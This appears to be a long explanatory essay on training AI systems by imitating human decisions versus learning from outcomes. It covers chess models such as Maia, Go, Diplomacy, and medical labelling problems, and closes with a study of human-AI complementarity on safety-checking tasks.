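Chess programs overtook the best human players about twenty years ago, so they have to be weakened to give an amateur a fair game, usually by limiting how many moves ahead they look. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether this limit also makes a program's choices more human. They took positions from games on the website Lichess and counted how often 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading chess program, picked the move the person had played.

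Versions of Stockfish with limited search matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. The strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones. Limiting Stockfish's search makes it lose more games, but not by making the mistakes that weak players make.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then built Maia, a family of nine models that predict human moves. Maia borrows its network design from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. The network receives the current position and the last six moves by each side, and gives a probability for every legal move. It is trained by behavioural cloning, which raises the probability of whatever move the person played, even if it was a blunder. Each model learned from 12 million games between players in a different 100-point rating band, from 1100 up to 1900. The same number of self-play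 games is enough to take Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, from random moves to superhuman strength.

Maia matched between 46% and 53% of human moves. Each Maia model was most accurate for players rated near its training band, usually in the band just above it. Leela never exceeded 46%, and each version predicted weak and strong players about equally well.

No model that names a single move can get close to 100%, because players with the same rating often choose different moves.

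AlphaZero and Leela use their networks to guide a tree search, which tries out possible continuations and shifts towards moves that lead to good positions. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a small search to Maia, its accuracy in predicting human moves fell by five to ten percentage points. The search can find a strong reply that the person overlooked, and then favour a different move from the one the person played. They therefore left search out, and Maia plays the move to which its network gives the highest probability.

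### Predicting blunders

Maia predicted players' good moves correctly more often than their bad ones, but it was almost always better than Leela even at predicting large mistakes. Because Maia predicts only the most likely move, it will miss most blunders that vary from player to player.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder, which they defined as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least ten percentage points. Half of the test cases were blunders, so guessing would have scored 50%. The network scored 67.7% when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings, the time left on their clocks and Stockfish's evaluation of the position. The Maia models did far worse at this task.

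For positions that had occurred many times, they also predicted whether more than 10% of players had blundered. Accuracy rose to 76.9%, possibly because grouping the decisions averages out some individual errors. But a 10% blunder rate is too low to count as a shared error. The positions also came almost entirely from the beginnings and ends of games, because middle-game positions rarely repeat.

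### Maia-3 and a stronger Leela

The nine original models can give inconsistent predictions. The model for one rating may find the right move in a position, the next may miss it, and the one after that may find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. In a random sample of positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of cases, compared with 1% for the original models.

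In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) built the latest version, Maia-3, on a new architecture, also called Chessformer. This transformer processes the board's 64 squares as separate items and learns how they relate to one another in a given position, so that it can link a rook to the squares the rook could reach. Monroe and colleagues compared Maia-3 with earlier systems on 884,049 positions from fast online games. The main comparison was with Allie, a 2025 model that processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text.

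| Model | Human moves matched | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (the version nearest the player's rating) | 51.6% | 92 million |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 55.4% | 5 million |
| Maia-3, largest version | 57.1% | 79 million |

Maia and Maia-2 received only the current position in this comparison, while the other models also received earlier ones. The earlier positions account for some of Maia-3's lead over those two, because its accuracy rose substantially when it received the previous seven.

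Monroe and colleagues also used Chessformer to make Leela stronger, this time training a network on Leela's games against itself to predict the moves that Leela's search favoured. With this network, Leela was rated more than 100 points higher than with an older network of about the same size. A 100-point lead corresponds to scoring about 64% against the weaker player. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks finished ahead of Stockfish in several elite computer tournaments.

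Monroe and colleagues conclude that human compatibility and performance need not conflict. Their architecture works for both goals, but no single model achieved both. Maia-3 learned from people's moves, including blunders, while the new Leela network learned from moves chosen by a superhuman search. A better architecture helps a network learn from whichever moves it is trained on, and those moves determine whether it becomes a good model of people or a strong player.

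### Which human biases Maia has

A model could match 57% of human moves without sharing any particular human weakness. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, tested for such weaknesses more directly. They started from a 2012 book about "invisible" moves, good moves that chess players tend to overlook. According to the book, players are drawn to aggressive moves such as captures and checks. They also follow rules taught in chess clubs, such as castling and bringing out the major pieces, and they overlook retreats and moves near the sides of the board.

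Shoresh and Loewenstein had the 1900-level Maia and a version of Leela suggest moves during games against Stockfish. They compared 10,000 pairs of suggestions from positions where the two disagreed. Maia suggested captures, checks, castling, and knight, bishop and queen moves more often than Leela did. Leela was more likely to suggest moves near the sides of the board. These differences fit the human biases, but Maia was no more reluctant to retreat than Leela.

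Most of the human biases examined appeared in Maia, with at least one exception, the tendency to retreat rarely. This exception is hard to interpret because Maia was compared with Leela. If Leela also retreats rarely, Maia could have the human bias without this comparison showing it.

The other results are also limited because they measure tendencies, which aren't necessarily mistakes. The capture is often the best move. A stricter test would collect positions where the best move is a quiet retreat or a move at the edge, and count how often people, Maia and Leela each miss it. The existing check makes it likely that Maia copied some human blind spots, but it doesn't show how many or how much they weaken its play.

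### Go without human games

Go offers the clearest comparison between learning from people and learning from results. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random moves and never saw a human game. In each position, its network guided a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, and the search usually found better moves than the network chose alone. Training then adjusted the network to match the search's choices more closely and to predict the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next searches stronger, and the cycle repeated through 4.9 million games in three days.

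Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design on human games from an online Go server. It predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did. But AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within 24 hours of starting its own training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

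The human-trained network had learned from amateurs' games, so this comparison didn't test how strong a network imitating professionals could become. A comparison with AlphaGo Master partly addresses this. Master used the same algorithm and architecture as AlphaGo Zero, but with human data and some hand-designed inputs, and it had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11 after 40 days of training. It's unclear how much of that margin came from training without human games, because the hand-designed inputs and the length of training could also have mattered.

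AlphaGo Zero's knowledge only partly overlapped with that of human players. It rediscovered several standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer variations that nobody had known. But it was slow to understand ladders, which are long chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board. Human beginners learn about ladders almost immediately.

### A penalty for departing from human play

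One way to balance imitation against results is to maximise the expected result minus a penalty for departing from an anchor policy, which here is a clone of human players.

Let τ(*a*) be the probability that the clone gives to move *a*, Q(*a*) the estimated value of that move, and π(*a*) the probability with which the new system plays it. The system chooses π to maximise

Σ π(*a*) × Q(*a*) − λ × Σ π(*a*) × log[π(*a*) / τ(*a*)]

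The first sum is the expected value. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of π from τ, which is zero when the two are identical and grows as π puts more probability on moves that are unlikely under the clone. λ sets the strength of the penalty for departing from human play.

The probabilities must add up to 1, so making one move more likely makes others less likely. At the best π, shifting a little probability from one move to another can't help, which means that the marginal benefit is the same for every move:

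Q(*a*) − λ × log[π(*a*) / τ(*a*)] − λ = constant

Solving this for π(*a*) gives

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) × exp(Q(*a*) / λ)

where the sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. Each move keeps its human probability, multiplied by a bonus that grows exponentially with its value.

Suppose people nearly always choose between two moves, and a third move that they play 1% of the time is much better.

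| λ | First move (τ = 0.70, Q = 0) | Second move (τ = 0.29, Q = 0.1) | Rare best move (τ = 0.01, Q = 0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 64.7% | 32.8% | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 23.5% | 26.5% | 49.9% | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 98.7% | 0.49 |

For λ = 0.1, the three weights are 0.70 × e⁰ = 0.70, 0.29 × e¹ ≈ 0.79 and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.48. They add up to about 2.97, and the third weight is about half of that.

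The system plays the best move more often than the most common one when the best move's advantage in value exceeds λ × log(0.70 / 0.01), or about 4.25λ. At λ = 0.1 the required advantage is 0.42, and the best move's advantage is 0.5. But if people played that move only once in a million times, the system would play it about once in 10,000. If τ is exactly zero for a move, the system never plays it, however good it is, because any positive probability would bring an infinite penalty.

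An anchor policy therefore corrects some blind spots much more easily than others. A modest λ is enough to promote the right move when a minority of people find it, but when hardly anyone does, the anchor makes the system miss it too. Lowering λ also won't help if Q, the system's estimate of the rare move's value, is wrong.

### When search improves both prediction and strength

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), Jacob, Wu and colleagues applied this idea to Maia and found that search could improve its predictions after all. The earlier attempt had used the settings of a standard chess engine, which give the human model too little weight.

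Their search tries 50 continuations per move. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + c × τ(*a*) × √N / (n(*a*) + 1)

where N is the number of times the search has passed through the position and n(*a*) is the number of times it has tried move *a* there. A large c keeps the search close to moves that people play, and a small c lets it chase value. The effect is similar to a penalty for departing from τ. However, the search implicitly measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so the exponential formula doesn't describe it exactly, and neither does the rule about moves with τ = 0.

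The table shows how often each version predicted the human move and how well the version with search scored against the clone alone. The chess scores are for the 1900-level Maia. For Go, the researchers trained their own clone on professional games.

| Setting | 1100-rated players' moves predicted | 1900-rated players' moves predicted | Score against the chess clone | Go professionals' moves predicted | Score against the Go clone |
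|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 51.1% | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| c = 10 | 51.2% | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| c = 5 | 51.3% | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| c = 2 | 50.8% | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 49.5% | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 47.4% | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

With c = 2, the 1900-level model predicted human moves more accurately than the clone and scored 88% in games against it. The accuracy gain was only about one percentage point, but that is around ten times the standard error.

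Search improved predictions most for stronger players with more time to think, who probably plan the most. It barely helped for players rated 1100. For players rated 1900, the gain rose from 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games to 2.2 in games that started with 15 minutes and added 15 seconds per move.

Some of the extra strength could come from averaging away individual errors, because both sides in these matches picked moves at random according to their probabilities. Jacob and colleagues repeated the matches at a temperature of 0.3, which favours the likeliest moves. The chess score fell from 72% to 62% with light search (c = 10), but stayed at about 93% with heavier search (c = 1). So averaging may explain a good part of the benefit of light search, but very little of that of heavier search.

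In these results, the clone could become stronger without giving up human-likeness because it started out weaker than the people it copied. The 1900-level Maia plays hundreds of rating points below the players in its training data, except in very fast games, where people also have little time to plan. Making such a clone stronger brings its play closer to theirs. Similarly, in the image tests, models that were less accurate than people shared more of people's errors as their accuracy improved.

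A score of 88% corresponds to a lead of about 350 rating points. If that lead carried over to games against people, it would make up much or all of the clone's deficit. Jacob and colleagues didn't test this, but the lower half of the table fits the explanation. From c = 2 to c = 0.5, the chess model's score against the clone rose from 88% to 94%, while its accuracy at predicting people fell from 54.3% to 52.4%. So there was a trade-off between playing well and predicting people, but it began only once search had supplied the planning that the clone lacked.

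### Diplomacy, where other players' habits matter

In chess and Go, a player who makes objectively good moves doesn't need to know how people usually play. That knowledge does matter in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and all reveal their orders at the same time. Nobody can get far without support from other players' units. In the "no-press" version, the players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

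Self-play is less reliable in games that require cooperation as well as competition. When two players have opposed interests, good self-play methods converge on a strategy that doesn't lose on average, whoever the opponent is. But players can cooperate under many different sets of conventions, and a program that has only played itself may settle on one that no human uses. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) compare this to language, since a program that invented its own way of communicating would almost certainly not arrive at English.

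Jacob and colleagues used the exponential formula directly in Diplomacy. With the penalty for departing from human play set at λ = 0.1, their system predicted human orders as accurately as the clone did, and its average score was 1.4 times as high. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders better than a search with no penalty did and scored about 5% higher.

Bakhtin and colleagues then built the anchor into self-play training and called the resulting agents Diplodocus. During planning, a Diplodocus agent assumes that players vary in how closely they follow the human clone, with λ ranging from 0.0001 to 0.1. After the first turn, the agent itself always plays with λ = 0.0001. At that value, a move that people choose 70 times less often than another needs an advantage of only about 0.0004 to overtake it. So the agent expects fairly human behaviour from others while hardly restricting its own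 choices.

Four agents played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, who didn't know which player was the agent. With seven players, an equal share of the points would be about 14%.

| Agent | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with a stronger human anchor | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with a weaker human anchor | 26% | 3 |
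| BRBot | learned to beat the human clone | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The ranking covers participants who played at least five games. Each score has a standard error of three or four percentage points, so Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or clearly better than BRBot. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of Diplomacy, which suggests that its weakness was in dealing with people.

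Starting self-play from a human clone didn't prevent the problem. The agent still drifted away from human play as it trained, so the penalty has to stay in place throughout training. BRBot has a different weakness. It learned to exploit the clone, which is more likely than people are to make very bad moves.

Human-likeness is therefore useful in Diplomacy in a way that it isn't in Go, but mostly for predicting the other players. The agent has no reason to copy their mistakes in its own moves, though the method may still lead it to copy some. On each turn, the agents consider at most 30 likely actions per player, which a network proposes. In Jacob and colleagues' version, that network is the human clone, so the system may never evaluate a brilliant order that no human would think of.

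### Blind spots that people don't have

Programs that learn without people can still have blind spots. Shoresh and Loewenstein describe a 2023 project in which researchers trained a program specifically to beat a superhuman Go program. It won by steering the game into unusual positions that the stronger program misjudged. The attacking program played poorly in general, and people could easily beat it. Chess also has collections of odd positions that superhuman programs fail to solve, even though a person can reason out the solution.

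These failures resemble the problem of a move with τ = 0. An anchored system neglects moves people hardly ever play, and a self-taught system gets little practice in positions it would never steer towards. The self-taught system trains against a copy of itself, so neither side is likely to expose a weakness they share.

Researchers have since tried to fix the Go programs by training them on the positions that had fooled them, by repeatedly training new attackers and defenders against each other, and by changing the network's architecture. These measures helped against known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat the programs. For the odd chess positions, other researchers have combined several programs with different styles of play, so that one may find what another misses.

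A model of human play might also help here, since people can correctly read many of the positions that these programs misjudge. Maia's suggestions would be weak on most moves, but a program could use them when its own evaluation differs sharply from the likely human choice. It would be hard to decide when to follow the human choice, because the superhuman program will be right in most such disagreements.

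## Training on expert opinions or on what happened to the patient

Developers of medical AI often train on doctors' opinions, because somebody would otherwise have to find out what was wrong with each patient. Chess and Go don't have this problem, since every game ends with a result that both players accept. In studies that compare the two kinds of training label, outcomes mostly do better than opinions. But outcome labels can also carry doctors' mistakes, because doctors decide which patients to test.

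### Predicting pain instead of radiologists' grades

Osteoarthritis of the knee wears away the joint. Radiologists grade it from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, from 0 to 4. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same X-ray grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, might make the same damage hurt more. Or the scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, might not measure some of the damage that causes pain.

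In 2021, researchers tested these explanations on repeated X-rays of 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. They used 2,877 of these people to train a network to predict how much pain each person reported in each knee, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 100 (none). They didn't discard the radiologists' opinions entirely. As a side task, the network also learned to predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists score:

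loss = (error in pain)² + λ × sum of (errors in radiologists' scores)²

The side task was meant to steer the network towards medically meaningful features, but the researchers chose its settings by how well it predicted pain.

They then tested the network on the other 1,295 people. Black patients' pain scores in this group were 10.6 points worse on average. To see how much of that gap a measure of severity could account for, the researchers fitted the formula

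pain score = constant + b × severity + g × group

where "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else. The size of g is the gap that remains between patients whose knees look equally bad. They did the same for income and education.

| Gap in pain score | No adjustment | Adjusted for radiologists' grade | Adjusted for network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 (9% accounted for) | 6.1 (43%) |
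| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 (16%) | 2.9 (32%) |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 (8%) | 3.7 (30%) |

So the X-rays contain information about pain that the grade leaves out. The network kept its advantage when the researchers sorted its predictions into five levels, so a finer scale doesn't explain it. The network also did more than give new weights to familiar signs. The grade and the 18 other features together explained only 73% of the variation in its predictions, and adjusting for them didn't weaken the link between its predictions and pain. The blind spot is in the scale, so all radiologists who apply the scale correctly will share it.

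Heat maps indicate that the network relied mostly on the area around the joint, but the researchers couldn't identify which features it used there. Its predictions explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade. The remaining gap of 6.1 points could come from causes outside the knee or from damage that doesn't show up on an X-ray.

Reported pain is also a human judgement, made by the patient. If Black patients reported more pain for reasons unrelated to their knees, and the network could detect from an X-ray that a patient was Black, it could predict more pain for Black patients and appear to explain the gap. The researchers found that its predictions still worked among patients of the same race, income and education, so it had found some real signal, but race may still have contributed.

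In another, more reassuring experiment, they trained a network on data with no Black patients, so it could not learn a link between being Black and reporting pain. The network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did. Networks trained on diverse groups of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The gain could come from learning kinds of damage that are more common among Black patients, or partly from recognising race.

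The choice of label could affect who gets surgery. If doctors used the network's prediction to define severe disease, but still classified the same number of knees as severe, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. The researchers call this analysis speculative because they didn't observe how surgeons decide.

### The same scans with different labels

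The knee study compared a network with a grading scale. A cleaner test is to train the same network twice, changing only the labels. Bhattacharya, Lim and colleagues (2022) did this in *Bridging the gap between prostate radiology and pathology through machine learning*, using MRI scans of 115 men who later had their prostates removed. Pathologists could examine the whole organ, and software matched slices of tissue to the scans.

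The researchers trained four network architectures on data from 75 of the men, using labels from three sources. Radiologists had outlined suspicious areas on the scans before surgery. A pathologist outlined cancer on the tissue. A "digital pathologist", a model trained to grade prostate tissue, marked the cancer either as whole tumours or pixel by pixel.

The researchers had removed false alarms from the radiologists' labels by keeping only outlines that contained cancer in the tissue. The remaining errors were missed tumours and outlines that were too small. Among the 40 men in the test group, radiologists had outlined 30 tumours large enough to count, compared with the pathologist's 44. Nine of the men had no confirmed outline from a radiologist, although all 40 had cancer.

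The next table shows how well each model detected cancer in the 40 men, measured against the pathologist's labels. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model rates a cancerous area as more suspicious than a healthy one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Architecture | Radiologist labels | Pathologist labels | Digital pathologist, whole tumours | Digital pathologist, pixels |
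|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPCNet | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Branched U-Net | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Three of the four architectures did better with the pathologist's labels than with the radiologists', and all four did better with the digital pathologist's whole-tumour labels. The digital labels may have helped because they covered every slice, while the human pathologist skipped some to save time. But most of the differences are small, and scores varied so much between patients that each figure is uncertain by about 0.03 to 0.05. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this uncertainty implies, because all the models were tested on the same men.

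It is less clear how well the models detected cancers that radiologists had missed. Bhattacharya and colleagues show scans on which the SPCNet trained on radiologists' labels overlooked a cancer, or marked too little of it, while versions trained on pathology labels found it. They don't report how many of the cancers missed by radiologists each model detected. The models' outlines overlapped most with the radiologists' whatever labels they were trained on, probably because radiologists outline the tumours that stand out most on MRI. Some of the tumours that radiologists missed may be too faint for a model to detect, even with better labels.

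The ranking changed in a second test group of 275 men, where the only labels available were radiologists' outlines confirmed by biopsy. Models trained on radiologists' labels came first or tied for first with all four architectures. SPCNet, for example, scored 0.84 with radiologists' labels and 0.81 with each of the other kinds of label. Missing a cancer that the radiologist had also missed couldn't lower a model's score in this group, because that cancer had no label.

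*Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* also shows, more plainly, that networks do better when tested against the kind of label they were trained on. Researchers trained networks to tell melanomas from harmless moles using 804 images, labelled either by dermatologists or by biopsy. They then tested each network against both kinds of label.

| Training labels | Accuracy against dermatologists | Accuracy against biopsies |
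|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsies | 64.5% | 73.8% |

A developer who had only dermatologists' labels would report an accuracy of 75% and never see the 64%.

### Heart traces and an unexpected winner

In *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* (May 2026), Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a network to detect heart attacks in which an artery is completely or almost completely blocked. They used 540,372 electrocardiograms (ECGs, traces of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency departments around Stockholm. Doctors usually check whether a section of the trace called the ST segment is raised, but many blockages don't raise it. The training labels instead recorded what a specialist found when threading a wire into the patient's arteries.

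The model detected 87% of these blockages while raising false alarms on 5% of other patients. Gustafsson and colleagues also tested it on ECGs from CODE-II, a Brazilian collection of 2.7 million traces with human labels (Abreu, Paixão and colleagues, 2025). The Swedish model was better than one trained on CODE-II at finding heart attacks with a raised ST segment, even though the test used human labels, the kind the CODE-II model was trained on.

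Gustafsson and colleagues conclude that a model trained on human labels can at best match the best humans, while outcome labels can take it further. The first claim is too strong, since a model that averages away individual errors can beat the people it learned from. The second is plausible, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two models also learned from different patients in different countries.

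The Brazilian model could score higher by repeating any blind spot in the Brazilian labels, but the Swedish model still beat it, which suggests that this advantage was small. A cardiologist reviewed ten of the Swedish model's apparent false alarms and found that eight showed a classic heart attack pattern. This supports the model's predictions, although the cardiologist knew what they were.

### How agreement with readers hides missed disease

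Most developers never make comparisons like these. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 33 of them, the test labels were people's readings of the same images the model was given.

They worked out what a score from such a test would mean if the model had learned nothing beyond its readers' labels. Let *s* be the share of the readers' positive cases that the model finds, *h* the share of real disease that the readers find, and *f* the model's rate of false alarms. Then

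share of real disease found = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

In a study of human cadavers, readers of a single digital X-ray found 27% of the disease that later showed up in the tissue. A model that agrees with such readers on 90% of their positive cases and has a 2% false alarm rate would find about 26% of real disease (0.90 × 0.27 + 0.02 × 0.73). The first term covers disease the readers saw, and the second covers disease they missed, which the model flags only as often as it flags a healthy tooth. If readers find 55%, a figure from living patients checked with CT scans, the model would find about 50%.

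These are illustrations, since a real model could do better or worse. If it had learned to treat the readers' missed cases as especially healthy, the second part of the formula would shrink towards zero. If it used traces of disease that readers don't notice, it would find more of those cases. Such traces seem to exist. Alkhattab and Bokhary cite work in which measurements of image texture separated healthy areas from areas where readers of the X-ray saw no disease but a CT scan did show it. Training on the readers' labels teaches a model to ignore this difference in texture.

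Researchers have tested one commercial product against both readers' opinions and CT scans. It found 92.3% of the disease that two readers had marked on 20 X-rays. In another study, on 334 X-rays with CT scans as the standard, it found 47.9% of the disease, while clinicians found 65.3%. The patients and conditions also differed between the studies, so the labels may account for only part of the drop.

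### When the medical record is the label

Labels taken from existing medical records can differ greatly from what an expert would see in the image. *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth* (2026) reports that experts found enlarged hearts in 979 of 1,998 chest X-rays recorded as "No Finding". *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compared labels taken from images with labels taken from the written reports. The reports were negative for 59% of the 794 positive image labels, and the image readings were negative for 40% of the positive report labels.

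Mullainathan and Obermeyer warned in 2017 that algorithms trained on health data could reproduce and even magnify doctors' errors. A diagnosis enters the record only if the patient seeks care, a doctor suspects the disease, and a test confirms it. A model that predicts recorded diagnoses therefore predicts whether all three things happen.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 heart attacks. Doctors recognise 80 in the first group and 40 in the second. A model trained on the records will estimate the risk at 8% in the first group and 4% in the second, although it is 10% in both. If the hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, it may move tests from the second group to the first. Next year's records might show 90 heart attacks in the first group and 20 in the second, and a model retrained on them would estimate an even larger difference in risk.

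### Outcomes exist only for patients whom doctors test

Replacing the recorded diagnosis with a definitive test result doesn't fully solve this, because doctors order the test only when they suspect something. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

In a hypothetical group of 100 patients with a nodule behind the collarbone, radiologists notice 20 of the nodules and send those patients for a biopsy. If a developer trains a model only on the biopsied patients, the training data includes only the 20 most visible nodules. If the developer instead counts everyone without a biopsy as clear, the other 80 patients get the wrong label. Training on the radiologists' readings would have produced the same mistake, even though every positive label now comes from a laboratory.

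The Swedish heart data have a milder version of this weakness. A heart attack entered the dataset only if the patient had a diagnosis and an examination of the arteries within seven days, so a patient whose heart attack nobody recognised could count as healthy. The labels are very good for identifying what kind of heart attack a diagnosed patient had, but less informative about attacks that doctors missed. The prostate study avoided much of this problem in its first group, because pathologists examined the whole organ and not just the areas that had looked suspicious. This was possible only for men who already needed surgery.

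### Separating mistakes from private knowledge

Selective labels also make it hard to tell who is right when a model and a doctor disagree. A doctor may not test a patient the model rates as high-risk, either by mistake or because of something that isn't in the model's data. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) tried to separate these explanations using data from 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital.

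Doctors tested for a blocked heart artery in 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of the patients they tested received treatment. The researchers trained a model on tested patients to predict, from information available on arrival, whether the test would lead to treatment. Many tests had little chance of helping. In the tenth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, about 1% received treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth.

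The model also identified high-risk patients whom doctors hadn't tested, but these predictions were unreliable. If they were right, testing these patients would have found 2,738 more cases, about ten times as many as doctors had found in the same sample. Much of the apparent disagreement between the model and the doctors came from information that only the doctors had, because they could see the patients, talk to them and look at their ECGs. When the researchers added ECG data for the patients who had it, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, including all of the highest-risk untested patients.

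Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore used the model only to pick out groups of patients, then checked what happened to them in the next 30 days. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had a serious heart problem or died. In the small group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% did, well above the 2% risk at which guidelines recommend considering a test.

Doctors seem to have overlooked the risk in at least some of these patients. If they had recognized it but judged the patients too frail for treatment, they would normally have ordered an ECG anyway, since it is cheap and harmless. Among high-risk patients who had received neither a test nor an ECG, 4.3% had a serious event, still more than twice the threshold.

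The last check used chance differences in how often hospital shifts sent patients for testing. More testing had no clear effect on patients overall. But among the fifth of patients at highest risk, those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those who arrived during the shifts that tested least, a reduction of about a third. The comparison depends on the shifts being otherwise alike, and it can't show whether testing would help patients whom no shift would have tested.

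The doctors also made systematic mistakes, neglecting many weaker signs and relying too much on typical symptoms such as chest pain. The simple formula that best predicted their testing decisions used 49 pieces of information, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. The doctors weighed those 49 fairly well, whereas Goldberg's psychologists lost accuracy mainly by giving their information the wrong weights. A model trained to copy the doctors' decisions would probably neglect the same signs.

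### An accurate measurement of the wrong thing

Even an outcome that hospitals record for everyone can mislead if it isn't the outcome that matters. Mullainathan (2021) describes American programmes that give extra help to people with several chronic illnesses. The programmes select people using algorithms, which already cover more than 100 million patients. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and two colleagues examined one such algorithm, which predicted the cost of each patient's care and used the prediction as a measure of need.

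The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one has bills of $10,000 a year and the other, who finds it harder to get care, has bills of $7,000. An algorithm that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second patient as needing less help. More data or a better network would only reinforce that ranking. The researchers could detect the bias because they also had records of the patients' illnesses, which showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

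## Human–AI teams and the value of different errors

Even a model trained on the right outcome makes mistakes, and in medicine a doctor usually makes the final decision. A hospital therefore needs to know how well the doctor and the model do together. Complementarity means that they do better together than either would alone, and it depends on which mistakes each makes as well as how many.

### How much a second judge can add

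Suppose a radiologist and a model each estimate the width of a nodule. Both are wrong by *b* on average, their estimates scatter around that average with variance σ², and the correlation between the two scatters is ρ. Each alone has a mean squared error of b² + σ². If the hospital averages the two estimates, the error is

b² + σ² × (1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging two estimates that share a bias *b* leaves the bias unchanged but reduces the scatter, because the variance of the average is (σ² + σ² + 2ρσ²) / 4.

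Suppose a person and a model both underestimate a width by 3 mm on average, and each one's estimates have a standard deviation of 4 mm. Each alone has a mean squared error of 25 mm². Averaging their estimates reduces this to 17 mm² if their scatter is independent, but leaves it at 25 mm² if their scatter is identical. Even if the scatter cancelled perfectly, the shared bias would leave an error of 9 mm². A model that overestimated the width by 3 mm would improve the average more because the biases would cancel, leaving an error of 8 mm² with independent scatter.

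Yes-or-no judgements don't average in this way. When two judges disagree, somebody has to choose between them, and the best possible result comes from a perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either judge has it. Its gain over the better judge is

min{share of cases where only the person is right, share where only the AI is right}

In the first section, the radiologist and Model A each missed five nodules, but different ones, so someone who always picked the correct reading of the two would get all 100 X-rays right. Model B missed the same five nodules as the radiologist, so choosing between their readings gains nothing.

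### People and AI on the same safety tasks

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured these shares on tasks that resemble checking an AI system. Their 3,957 items came from eight datasets. Some ask whether a robot's plan is dangerous or whether an AI is being deceptive, and others test factual knowledge or reasoning. The 416 raters, recruited online, gave 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each item unaided, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The researchers compared these answers mainly with Claude Sonnet's.

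| Who was right | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Both | 49.8% |
| Only the human committee | 12.7% |
| Only the AI | 15.5% |
| Neither | 22.0% |

The committees were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. A perfect selector, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would have reached 78.0%. If the two sides' mistakes had been independent, the selector would have reached about 87%, so the overlap in errors reduced the possible gain by about nine points. The researchers picked tasks on which AI models still made many mistakes, so the near-tie is weak evidence about other tasks.

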